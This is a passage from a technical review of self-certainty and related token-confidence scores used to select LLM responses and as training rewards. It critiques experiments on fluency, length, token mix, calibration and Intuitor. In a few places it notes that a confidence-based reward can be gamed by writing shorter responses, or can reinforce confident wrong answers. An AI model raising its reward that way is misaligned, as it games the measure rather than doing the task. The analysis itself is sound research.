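1. Sample 2, 4 or 8 candidates for the next reasoning step. A step usually ends at a blank line and has at most 300 tokens.
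2. Average self-certainty over the tokens of each candidate.
3. Add the most self-certain candidate to the response and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the response contains a final answer or reaches 40 steps.

This method uses full self-certainty, not the top-K version. It doesn't need answers that a program can match, but it generates extra text. With eight candidates per step, it discards seven-eighths of the text, so it takes about as much compute as sampling eight complete responses of the same length. The model also has to finish all the candidates for one step before starting the next.

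Legrand and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. On MATH500, choosing steps by self-certainty was generally more accurate than generating a single response, even with two candidates per step. In several cases it matched or beat a majority vote over the same number of responses.

They repeated the test on 100 GSM8K questions in English and in Danish translation. The models did much worse in Danish, but selecting steps improved accuracy by a similar proportion in both languages. Accuracy was sometimes up to four times that of a single response, as with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method also usually beat voting.

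These comparisons may favor the method. A majority vote over two responses can't improve on a single response, so it is a weak baseline. The single responses were limited to 1,500 tokens, while the method could use up to 12,000 (40 steps of up to 300 tokens each), so some of the gain may come from having room to finish. The greedy baseline is also unclear, because Legrand and colleagues ran it eight times to measure its variability, but true greedy decoding should give the same response each time.

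They then tested whether selection was necessary at every step. On 100 MATH500 questions, they selected among 16 candidates from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for only the first few steps, then let it write the rest normally. This was more accurate than selecting at all 40 steps. In a further test on all five models, selecting at only the first three steps gave most of the improvement.

Choosing among candidates only at the early steps also takes much less computation. For a ten-step solution, choosing among 16 candidates at each of the first three steps means the model writes 55 steps in total, compared with 160 if it does so at every step.

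Legrand and colleagues think that selecting at every step pushes the model too far toward confident text and worsens its reasoning. This resembles the problem with outliers when picking the highest score from a large pool. In step-by-step selection, the damage can also build up, because the model continues from the steps already chosen.

### Where errors show

How well each method works depends on where mistakes affect the model's confidence. A plain average works best if an error lowers confidence in everything that follows. The lowest window works best if an error causes a long dip somewhere in the trace. The final stretch works best if confidence is still low when the model settles on an answer. Using the first few steps works only if the model is less confident in bad starts than in good ones.

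For long traces, scoring the end seems to work better than scoring the beginning. When Fu and colleagues kept the 10% of traces with the highest confidence in their first tenth, average accuracy fell from the plain vote's 83.0% to 81.9%. Using the last tenth instead raised it to 84.6%. Liu and colleagues also found late windows more informative than early ones, and Zhou and colleagues found that early tokens were useful for judging a question's difficulty but not for choosing among its answers.

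Zhou and colleagues also tried scoring only the tokens of the final answer. With the logit gap, this raised the within-question AUROC slightly, from 0.615 for the whole response to 0.633, which is still weak.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, reached the opposite conclusion using a different signal. They interrupt a trace at intervals, make the model give a trial answer, and measure confidence as the average probability of that answer's tokens. Confidence separated right from wrong traces better at early steps than at later ones, because it later rose even in traces heading for a wrong answer. Their method stops a trace when the trial answers become confident enough or stay unstable for too long, and used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than letting traces finish.

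But Hosseini and colleagues compare average confidence across traces from many questions, so the early difference may partly reflect how hard the questions are. The same problem affects Legrand and colleagues' finding that correct responses are more self-certain from their earliest steps.

Legrand and colleagues' experiment with the first three steps is better evidence that early choices matter, because all the candidates at each step continue the same response. It may not conflict with the results on long traces. The first 1,000 tokens may be only a small part of a reasoning model's response, but the models they tested could often finish a solution in that many tokens, so three steps could be a third of the work or more. Replacing a poor first step also changes everything the model writes afterwards, while scoring finished traces can only help choose among them.

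Token probabilities may also miss information that the model's internal state holds early in a trace. Liang and colleagues trained a small scorer on that state at the end of each reasoning step, using 10,000 traces marked right or wrong. Even early in a trace, the scorer was better than average token confidence at ranking right traces above wrong ones for the same question. Using it to stop weak traces and weight the votes gave higher accuracy than DeepConf in 13 of 15 comparisons.

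## What raises the score besides correctness

Self-certainty measures how sharply a model predicts the text of a response, which depends on the response's style as well as its correctness. A wrong solution may consist of very predictable sentences or contain an unusual number of digits. It may also be short, which some confidence scores favor. If these features raise self-certainty enough, best-of-N will sometimes choose a response for its style.

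### Hiding the reasoning

Kim and Kim tested whether confidence scores reflect the reasoning in a response or only its fluency (how natural each sentence is by itself). They sampled ten responses to each question from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The questions came from MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and two multiple-choice tests of logical reasoning, LogiQA and AR-LSAT.

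They split each response into steps at punctuation marks. Normally, the model's distribution for token $l$ of step $k$ is

$$p(\cdot \mid x, s^1, \ldots, s^{k-1}, s^k_{<l})$$

where $x$ is the question, $s^1$ to $s^{k-1}$ are the earlier steps, and $s^k_{<l}$ is the part of the current step that comes before the token. Kim and Kim recomputed the scores under several disruptions:

- hiding the earlier steps, so that only $x$ and $s^k_{<l}$ remain
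- hiding the question as well
- shuffling the steps into a random order
- scoring the response with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only 0.5 billion parameters, instead of a model the size of the one that wrote it
- having GPT-4o mini reword each step separately
- cutting off the end of the response

Kim and Kim then checked whether the response with the best score was still correct. If a score depends on whether each step follows from the ones before it, these disruptions should make it much worse at selecting correct responses. They report that accuracy fell by less than 1% on average and sometimes rose. They conclude that self-certainty, average log-probability and entropy mainly measure fluency.

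### Comparing the drop with a random choice

Whether a drop in accuracy is small depends on how much the score had improved on random choice. Suppose a random response is right 50% of the time and the most self-certain one is right 55% of the time. If shuffling the steps lowers the 55% to 52%, accuracy falls by only 3 points, but those 3 points are 60% of the score's gain over random choice.

Kim and Kim report the accuracy of a random choice for only one combination of model and benchmark, Phi-3.5-mini on GPQA-Diamond, where it is 23.9%. In their main results for that combination, selecting by confidence is 21.72% accurate before any disruption and 24.24% accurate with the earlier steps hidden. Selecting by confidence was already no better than chance, so hiding the steps could hardly make it worse.

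An appendix gives results for self-certainty alone under two of the disruptions. The table shows some of these results and the average over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Steps shuffled | Scored by the 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 97.6% | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 61.1% | 62.1% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AR-LSAT | 85.7% | 83.5% | 75.2% |
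| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 52.2% | 46.2% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 89.5% | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 46.6% | 42.4% | 44.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 84.8% | 81.8% | 82.9% |
| Average of all 15 | 58.6% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

The average drops are 1.3 and 2.3 points, but the Llama model loses much more on math. Kang and colleagues tested the same model on math, which gives a rough idea of how much self-certainty gains over a random choice. With eight samples, it beat taking the first answer by 5.6 points on MATH and 5.2 on GSM8K. In the table, the drop from shuffling the steps is 6.0 points on MATH-500 and 3.9 on GSM8K, so shuffling seems to remove all of the gain on MATH-500 and about three-quarters of it on GSM8K. Using the small evaluator seems to remove about two-thirds of the gain on both.

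These fractions are only estimates, because Kang and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature and used the full MATH test set. Still, the fractions suggest that, for this model, self-certainty depends heavily on the order of the steps and on the ability of the model computing it. Fluency alone wouldn't explain that, since shuffling leaves the wording of every step unchanged.

Shuffling affects Qwen3-8B much less. The model answers nearly all of MATH-500 and GSM8K correctly, so almost any way of choosing among its answers would do well on them. Accuracy has more room to fall on AR-LSAT, where the small evaluator lowered it by 10.4 points, or 24 of the 230 questions.

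The same problem affects the tests of rewording and cutting, which Kim and Kim ran only with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. Rewording the steps lowered self-certainty's accuracy by 0.2 points, or one question in 500. Accuracy also stayed about the same when they scored only the beginning of each response. But on the harder questions that Zhou and colleagues gave the same model, early scores didn't separate right responses from wrong ones. The cut responses probably did well because most of the responses to choose from were right.

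It is also unclear how much text the cuts removed, because Kim and Kim give the limits in characters in one place and in tokens in another. Their responses averaged about 22,000 characters, or very roughly 6,000 tokens, so a limit of 10,000 tokens would not have cut most of them.

### Conflicting figures

Kim and Kim's revised paper still contains figures that can't all be right. According to the text, the main tables average the results of the three confidence scores. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the main tables give 36.39%, but the appendix gives about 96% for each score. For the same model on AR-LSAT, the main tables give 22.61% and the appendix gives 80% to 86%.

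The appendix is more plausible. In the main tables, all three models score between 30% and 37% on GSM8K, but Kang and colleagues got 87% with the same Llama model. The software may have failed to extract many of the final answers. If it marked many right answers wrong regardless of which response was selected, it would also have made the effect of every disruption look smaller.

The text and the tables disagree too, apparently because the text still gives results from the first version. The table compares their figures for the average changes when the earlier steps are hidden.

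| Model | Change according to the text | Change according to the main table |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.75 points | −1.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.4 points | −2.3 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −6.9 points | −0.2 points |

Some drops in the main table are large. With the earlier steps hidden, Qwen3-8B falls from 52.02% to 45.45% on GPQA-Diamond, and the Llama model falls from 46.20% to 39.40% on MATH-500. Hiding the question as well lowers the scores to 42.93% and 36.40%. Even if these figures are correct, they are hard to reconcile with an average loss of less than 1%.

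Kim and Kim also propose a replacement score that subtracts part of the disrupted score from the original:

$$R_{\text{causal}} = R - \alpha \hat{R}$$

$R$ is the ordinary score, $\hat{R}$ is the score with context hidden, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The subtraction should remove fluency, which both scores share, and leave the part that depends on earlier steps. In the text, average accuracy is 39.11% for this score and 38.72% for self-certainty. But in the appendix, self-certainty is ahead on average for all three models, by 0.4 points for Qwen3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini and 1.2 for the Llama model. So there is no good evidence that replacing self-certainty with this score leads to better choices.

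### Mistakes within a single step

Even if hiding the earlier steps had changed nothing, the scores could still reflect more than fluency, because some mistakes are visible in a single step. In the glasses question, pricing "the other 15 glasses" at $3 is a misreading of the question, and a model given only the question and that step could assign it a lower probability than a correct step. Other mistakes can be detected only with an earlier step. In the quadratic example, nobody can tell that $(x-4)(x-4)$ is wrong without the equation it is meant to factor.

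Hiding earlier steps should therefore remove a score's ability to detect the second kind of mistake but not the first. Hiding the question too removes much of the remaining ability. Shuffling the steps has a milder effect, because the question stays visible and any given earlier step still has an even chance of coming before the later one. The small evaluator also has some ability to follow the reasoning. Li and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and a vote among its answers got 41% of GSM8K right.

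A more direct test of fluency would keep the reasoning fixed and change the style. For example, researchers could take a right and a wrong response to the same question, rewrite the wrong one in smoother prose without correcting it, and see how often its score rises above the right one's. The rewording experiment comes closest, but its rewrites were all in the same formal style.

### Digits, symbols and words

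Some kinds of token score higher than others, regardless of how good the reasoning is. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the top-20 version of self-certainty over 660,480 responses from their five models, sorting tokens by the characters in them. About 42% of the tokens were words or parts of words, 23% were punctuation, spaces or formatting, 20% were mathematical symbols and variables, and 15% contained digits.

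| Model | Words | Punctuation and formatting | Mathematical symbols | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 17.7 | 18.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.4 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 10.6 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 13.7 | 16.0 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 14.7 |

The order is the same for every model, and words scored lowest on all three benchmarks. This is probably because the model often copies digits from the question or gets them from a simple calculation, which leaves it few alternatives. Words leave it more, since a sentence can usually continue in several ways that mean the same thing.

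Formatting alone can therefore change a response's average self-certainty. Suppose Qwen3-8B solves a problem twice with the same reasoning. The first solution explains each step in sentences, and its tokens are 60% words, 20% punctuation and formatting, 10% symbols and 10% digits. The second mostly lists equations, and its tokens are 40% words and 20% each of the other three kinds. If every token scores the average for its kind, the first solution scores 15.5 and the second 17.1.

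This might help explain why the worst answer to the glasses question had the highest self-certainty. Summing a geometric series takes a formula and a lot of arithmetic, so that answer may have contained more symbols and digits than the others. Kang and colleagues don't report scores by token type, so this is only a guess.

The later pieces of a split word also score higher than the first. Tokenizers split many longer or rarer words into pieces, and once a model has written the first piece, the rest is often easy to predict. In words of two pieces, the first averaged 12.2 and the second 18.2 over the five models. In words of three pieces, the averages were 11.4, 17.2 and 18.7. The three pieces together average 15.8, well above the 11.7 for word tokens overall, so using long technical terms can raise a response's score. The effect should be small, because split words made up only about 6% of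 the tokens.

### How much the mix of tokens matters

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of correcting for the mix of tokens, and none helped much. This suggests that the mix isn't the main reason self-certainty ranks responses badly.

Counting only the first token of each word or number raised self-certainty's within-question AUROC by 0.002, from 0.615. Ignoring digits, along with a few tokens that fit no category, raised it by 0.005. Both differences could be due to chance. The first correction slightly improved results on the AIME questions and slightly worsened them on GPQA-Diamond.

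A third correction used the logit gap, which had performed about as well as self-certainty. It averaged the gap separately over words, punctuation, symbols and digits, then weighted the four averages equally, so that a response couldn't score higher just by containing more digits. The within-question AUROC rose from about 0.615 to 0.626, with improvements for four of the five models. The cross-question index rose more, from 0.738 to 0.760, perhaps because the mix of tokens varies more between questions than between answers to the same question.

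The mix of tokens affects the score but is only a minor reason it ranks responses poorly. Right and wrong responses to the same question often contain similar proportions of words and numbers. Correcting for this mix may be more useful when responses differ greatly in format, for example when only some use tables or code.

All of these measurements use the top 20 tokens, and the effects on full self-certainty could be quite different. In the earlier example of a story that could continue with one word or with any of 100, full self-certainty is almost the same in both cases, but top-20 confidence falls from about 27 with one plausible word to 4.6 with 100, because all 20 tokens counted are then plausible. In a real model, the probabilities of the other tokens would probably change too, so full self-certainty might also be lower for words than for digits, but the top-20 data aren't enough to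 calculate the difference.

### Longer steps

The number of paragraph breaks in a response can affect its confidence score. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, studied average log-probability and entropy as ways of choosing training data. They collected 20 responses to each of 800 math problems, five from each of four large reasoning models, and scored them with Qwen3-4B-Base. Both scores favored responses with longer steps.

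If two responses have the same number of tokens, the one with fewer steps has a higher average log-probability, because the first token of a step is usually improbable. The model could begin the step in many ways. In one example, an eight-token step begins with "But", which has a log-probability of −6.69, and the step averages −2.15. Another step also begins with an improbable "But", at −5.48, but it has 67 tokens and averages −0.41.

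Wang and colleagues tried leaving the first token of each step out of the average. They also tried keeping it and using regression to estimate and subtract the effect of the proportion of first tokens. Models trained on responses chosen by these two methods were on average 6.28% and 9.08% more accurate, respectively, than models trained on responses chosen by an existing log-probability method.

They didn't test self-certainty, and their responses came from four models with different writing habits. Responses from a single model probably differ less in step length, so the effect on best-of-N may be smaller. But any score averaged over tokens could have the same problem if step openings score low. The first pieces of split words score low on top-20 self-certainty, apparently for the same reason.

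### Does self-certainty depend on length?

A score averaged over tokens can still depend on the length of the response. Suppose every response ends with 50 tokens of standard wording that average 23 per token, while the rest average 16. A response of 200 tokens then scores 17.75, and one of 1,000 tokens scores 16.35, although the model was equally sure of its reasoning in both.

Kang and colleagues say that self-certainty hardly varies with length, whereas perplexity, entropy and the other scores they tested favor longer responses. They consider this an important advantage because it prevents a model from raising its score by adding meaningless text. Their evidence is a plot of each score against the number of characters in a response, using 64 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each LiveBench-Math question.

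The paper doesn't give a correlation between self-certainty and response length, and its plot combines responses to all the questions. Best-of-N only compares responses to the same question, and a lack of correlation across questions doesn't rule out one within each question. For example, if the model was more certain about questions with longer responses, that could hide a tendency for self-certainty to favor shorter responses to any given question.

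Mallappa made that comparison for top-20 confidence, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model answered 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems 16 times each, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Mallappa mainly tested DeepConf's lowest-window score, with windows of 2,048 tokens. The table gives within-question AUROCs.

| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest response first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
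| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Choosing the shortest response was clearly better than using the confidence score on MATH500 and about equal to it on GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of length, using differences between responses to the same problem, and ranked the responses by the remainder. This ranking was no better than guessing on either benchmark. The same happened with the average confidence over the whole response, the closest of these scores to self-certainty.

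Only 31 of the MATH500 problems and 96 of the GSM8K problems had both right and wrong responses to compare. The 95% interval for the corrected MATH500 figure runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so the score could still carry a modest amount of information beyond length on MATH500.

### Why the lowest window favors short responses

Much of the effect comes from taking a minimum, which can fall but never rise as a response gets longer. Mallappa measured this within single responses of at least 6,144 tokens. Scoring the first 6,144 tokens instead of the first 2,048 lowered the minimum window score by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K.

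The size of the drop depends on how slowly confidence changes. If it varied independently from token to token, averaging over 2,048 tokens would cancel most of the variation, and extra windows would hardly affect the drop. When Mallappa put the same confidence values in random order, the drop shrank to 0.15. In the real responses, confidence drifts up and down over thousands of tokens, so some windows have much lower averages than others.

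An average over the whole response doesn't have this problem. Among correct responses on MATH500, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for the lowest window but only −0.08 for average confidence. That agrees with what Kang and colleagues say about self-certainty. On GSM8K, however, the correlation for average confidence was −0.50. Taking a minimum can't explain this, because average confidence doesn't use one.

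### Length as a sign of trouble

Removing the effect of length may also remove some of what a confidence score is meant to detect. A model that struggles with a problem often tries one approach after another, which makes its response longer and could also make it less certain. Its low confidence would then be a sign that it is struggling, but the correction would attribute all of it to length.

For someone choosing a response, though, it makes little difference which of the two is the cause. Length is trivial to measure and doesn't require token probabilities, so a confidence score is worth using only if it does better than length. Mallappa recommends reporting results for length alone in any test of confidence scores. Kang and colleagues didn't include this baseline, so it isn't known whether self-certainty would beat choosing the shortest response in their experiments.

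The direction of the effect also differs between the two studies. Perplexity and entropy favored longer responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while top-20 confidence favored shorter ones from the small reasoning model. The difference may come from the scores used, but also from what the extra text contains. In a reasoning model, the extra text often reconsiders earlier steps, and Mallappa found that confidence drops at words such as "wait". In a model that writes short solutions, an unusually long response may just repeat itself, and repetition is easy to predict. A preference for short responses would matter more if the score became a training reward, because the model could raise its reward by writing less.

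Mallappa's results don't show whether full self-certainty depends on length, because they come from one small model and use only the 20 most likely tokens. Larger models on harder problems may behave differently. The plot from Kang and colleagues uses full self-certainty but doesn't compare responses to the same question.

### Responses without an answer

Repetition is also one reason perplexity tends to favor responses that never reach an answer. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2, then gets stuck repeating one line for another 1,700 tokens. After a few copies, the next one is almost certain, so the repeated tokens might average −0.001. The average for the whole response rises to −0.03, and its perplexity falls from 1.22 to 1.03, which is much better than that of most complete solutions.

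On level 4 of MATH, by contrast, self-certainty tended to rank responses with no answer low, even though a model that is repeating itself should have sharply peaked distributions. Self-certainty depends mostly on very unlikely tokens, and their probabilities may stay higher in repetitive text than in a normal solution, which would lower the score. Kang and colleagues don't test this, and they don't separate responses that repeat from those that stop early.

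Kang and colleagues discarded responses that contained no answer before their main comparisons. Mallappa also left them out when measuring AUROC, although 17.7% of the MATH500 responses reached the token limit. Neither study therefore shows how often self-certainty would choose an unfinished response from a reasoning model.

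## Confidently wrong answers and the training that produces them

Self-certainty measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are for each next token, regardless of whether the text is true. If a model misreads a question but its probabilities stay concentrated, its wrong answer can therefore score as high as a right one.

Majority voting fails on many of the same questions, when most samples share the misreading. Picking the most self-certain answer could get some of these questions right, but only if a correct sample scored higher than every wrong one.

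### Firm answers on both sides of a split vote

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, with 64 samples per question. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

Average accuracy still rose slightly with voting, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting helped on fewer questions than it harmed, but the gains were larger on average. A question counts as harmed however small the loss. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a large vote will almost never be right, so the question counts as harmed although accuracy on it fell by only 5 points.

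Bahuguna then measured how strongly the Qwen model favored its answers, using the gap in log-probability between the option letter it chose and the next most likely letter. Among samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the median gap was at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one in favor of the chosen letter. At least 75.5% of these samples had a gap above 10, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to one. Both figures come from 69 questions that Bahuguna had not examined before setting the test's thresholds.

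When most samples answer C and one answers B, the B sample is usually just as confident. Across all questions, 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones had a gap above 10, a small but real difference. The difference between right and wrong samples for the same question was −1.4 points (95% interval −5.0 to 2.2). Zhou and colleagues found a similar contrast for self-certainty, though their within-question effect was weak rather than absent.

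The enormous odds are less surprising given that the model writes about 600 tokens on average and has usually reached its conclusion before it gets to the option letter. The letter then does little more than repeat that conclusion. Bahuguna interprets the result this way too. Self-certainty averages over all the tokens in a response, so this test doesn't show that the dissenting samples would also have high self-certainty.

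Average token entropy, which is more similar to self-certainty, also did badly at predicting which questions voting would harm, with an AUROC of 0.631 for Qwen and 0.523 for Llama. When Bahuguna used it to decide whether to stop at four samples or take a full vote, accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of always taking the full vote.

### The same wrong answer in every run

A second audit shows that confident mistakes can persist when the prompt changes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate computer science course ran models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on GPQA-Diamond and AIME questions. They wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question, 265,000 in total. The table gives the GPQA results. A question counts as "confidently wrong" in a run if at least 80% of the samples agree and at most 30% are right.

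| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong | Questions confidently wrong in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 28% |

The larger model's answers to the same question agreed with each other more often, but the model was no more accurate. Its majority answer was right 48% of the time, compared with 52% for the smaller model. In a later run on 48 of the questions with a fixed prompt, both models scored 48%, and the larger model's answers again agreed more often.

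Each model answered each question only about 2.5 times on average, so "every run" usually means two or three runs. Even so, bad luck in sampling is very unlikely to explain why 28% of questions got confidently wrong answers in every run.

Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the apparent confidence depended on their position, so some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. In a smaller test, two Claude models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than they would by chance, so shared mistakes can also affect a vote among different companies' models.

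In this audit, GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement on 59% of results with or without written reasoning, but reasoning lowered the share of those results that were wrong from 39% to 28%. This is compatible with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes the remaining wrong answers agree more, because reasoning also reduces the number of wrong answers.

Ding measured agreement among answers rather than token probabilities, and used models from 2025. The audit is good evidence that a vote can be wrong even when agreement is high, but only indirect evidence about self-certainty.

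### When a training step raises self-certainty

Language models make confident mistakes partly because of how training changes the next-token distribution. Training usually raises the log-probability of some target token $t$, such as the next token of an example answer or a token from a response that earned a reward. Kang and colleagues worked out when this also raises self-certainty.

As given earlier, the derivative of self-certainty at one position with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1/V$. The derivative of $\log p_t$ with respect to the same logit is $1 - p_k$ if $k$ is the target and $-p_k$ otherwise. A small training step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the logits by

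$$\Delta z_k = \eta\,(\delta_{kt} - p_k)$$

where $\delta_{kt}$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Multiplying each change by its effect on self-certainty and adding up gives

$$\Delta\,\text{Self-certainty} \approx \eta\sum_k \left(p_k - \frac{1}{V}\right)(\delta_{kt} - p_k) = \eta\left(p_t - \sum_k p_k^2\right)$$

The $1/V$ terms drop out because the changes in the logits add up to zero. So a small step raises self-certainty exactly when

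$$p_t > \sum_k p_k^2$$

The right-hand side is the Gini score from earlier. It is also the average probability of a token drawn from the distribution, so the target must be more probable than a typical draw.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sum of squares is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

| Target token | Probability | Probability minus 0.38 | Self-certainty |
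|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.12 | Rises |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.08 | Falls |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.18 | Falls |

The condition can hold whether or not the target is correct. Suppose the first token begins a wrong answer and the second begins the right one. Training on the wrong answer raises self-certainty, and training on the right answer lowers it, at least at first.

The fall is temporary if training continues. If the third token is the target, its probability grows until it passes the sum of squares. By the time it reaches 0.4, the other two have about 0.35 and 0.25, the sum is about 0.35, and further steps raise self-certainty. Correcting a firm mistake therefore takes the model through a less certain stage, while reinforcing the mistake never does. The most probable token always meets the condition, except when all tokens are equally likely. (Kang and colleagues mention only the exception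 for a distribution with all its probability on one token, which a softmax can approach but not reach.)

Kang and colleagues cite this result in support of self-certainty, since training that makes desired tokens more likely also tends to raise their score. The argument is fair when the training targets are right, but training tends to raise the score just as much for errors in the training data and for wrong answers that a flawed reward reinforces.

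The condition also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own samples. If the target is a token the model drew, $p_t$ averages exactly $\sum_k p_k^2$, so small steps that reinforce every sample equally would leave self-certainty unchanged on average. Self-certainty rises when the reward favors samples whose tokens were more probable than a typical draw.

This analysis assumes that the logits at one position can move independently. In a real model, a training step changes weights that every position shares, so the effect on a whole response can differ from the sum of these small effects.

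### Instruction tuning sharpens wrong choices too

Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) used short trivia questions to compare Qwen and Llama models before and after this stage. They looked at the first token of the answer, which usually settles what a tuned model will answer.

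In 16% to 47% of the tuned models' wrong answers, the model had put at least 20% of its probability on tokens that could begin a correct answer. The share was higher in larger models. About four-fifths of these cases are ambiguous evidence that the model had learned the correct answer. In one example, the correct answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", so a high probability for "Adam" could come from either name.

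The clearer cases are errors whose first token already belongs to a different answer. In these, the probability of the wrong token rose with the size of the tuned model, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. It stayed near 0.30 in base models of the same sizes. Yeom and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models concentrate more probability on one answer, whether it is right or wrong. However, these cases are only 3% to 10% of the tuned models' errors, and the largest Qwen model comes from an older generation than the small ones.

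The effect on calibration is easier to see. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, comparing the probabilities the models gave to the four options with how often those options were right. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but added 13.1 points to the calibration error. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the error rose from 4% to 24%, while accuracy rose by only 2 points. Using the usual chat format for the question added another 2.7 points of error on average.

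A model's confidence in an answer also depended partly on who appeared to have written it. P(True) was 15.8 points higher when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as a user's.

Worse calibration doesn't necessarily make self-certainty worse at choosing among answers. It does so only when wrong responses gain more certainty than right ones, or when both get so close to certainty that chance differences decide the order. Neither paper measured self-certainty, which depends mostly on very unlikely tokens, but their results show that a tuned model's confidence partly reflects how its developers trained it to respond.

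### Rewarding the model for being certain

Training can also raise self-certainty on purpose, not only as a side effect. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Intuitor. The team includes all three researchers who wrote the original self-certainty paper.

Intuitor builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses. GRPO normally checks each one against a known answer and gives it a reward. It then computes an advantage for response $i$ from its reward $u_i$:

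$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(u)}$$

Training makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. Intuitor changes only the reward, replacing the check against a known answer with self-certainty.

The table illustrates this effect by listing the advantages each reward would assign to the six responses to the glasses question, calculated with the population standard deviation.

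| Answer | Self-certainty | Advantage, rewarding self-certainty | Advantage, rewarding the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.50 | 17.13 | 1.54 | −0.71 |
| 64 (correct) | 16.94 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| 64 (correct) | 16.36 | −0.18 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 16.21 | −0.51 | −0.71 |
| 50 | 16.13 | −0.69 | −0.71 |
| 50 | 15.87 | −1.27 | −0.71 |

Intuitor would reinforce the wrong answer of 12.50 most strongly, reinforce one correct response and slightly discourage the other. It would also discourage 50, which a reward based on majority voting would reinforce. Because Intuitor divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be the same if the scores were a hundred times closer together, so even meaningless differences in score affect training as much as large ones.

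Such mistakes may average out over thousands of problems. Self-certainty is higher for the better response more often than not, even among responses to the same question, so training on it should on balance favor better responses. It requires no answer key, test programs or human ratings, and unlike a right-or-wrong mark, it distinguishes between two responses that are both right or both wrong. Zhao and colleagues expect this to matter most where people can't check the answers, including future tasks on which models exceed human ability.

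### Intuitor's early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. The table compares three rewards by accuracy, in percent.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
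| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On math, training with self-certainty produced most of the improvement that training with correct answers did, without using any answers. On the two programming benchmarks, it did clearly better than training with correct answers, although none of the training problems involved code. The model had started to reason in words before writing its program, and Zhao and colleagues think this explains the gain.

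After only ten training steps, the model trained on self-certainty scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, compared with 75.8% and 59.6% for the model trained on correct answers. The rest of the training improved its programming, but its final scores on both math benchmarks were slightly lower than these early ones.

Some of the early improvement probably comes from learning to respond coherently. Training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%. The first score was so low because the model wrote repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. A model can't learn that much arithmetic from its own confidence, so the knowledge must already have been there, and the training made it usable. The method failed to raise the accuracy of a Llama 3.2 base model that also started near zero.

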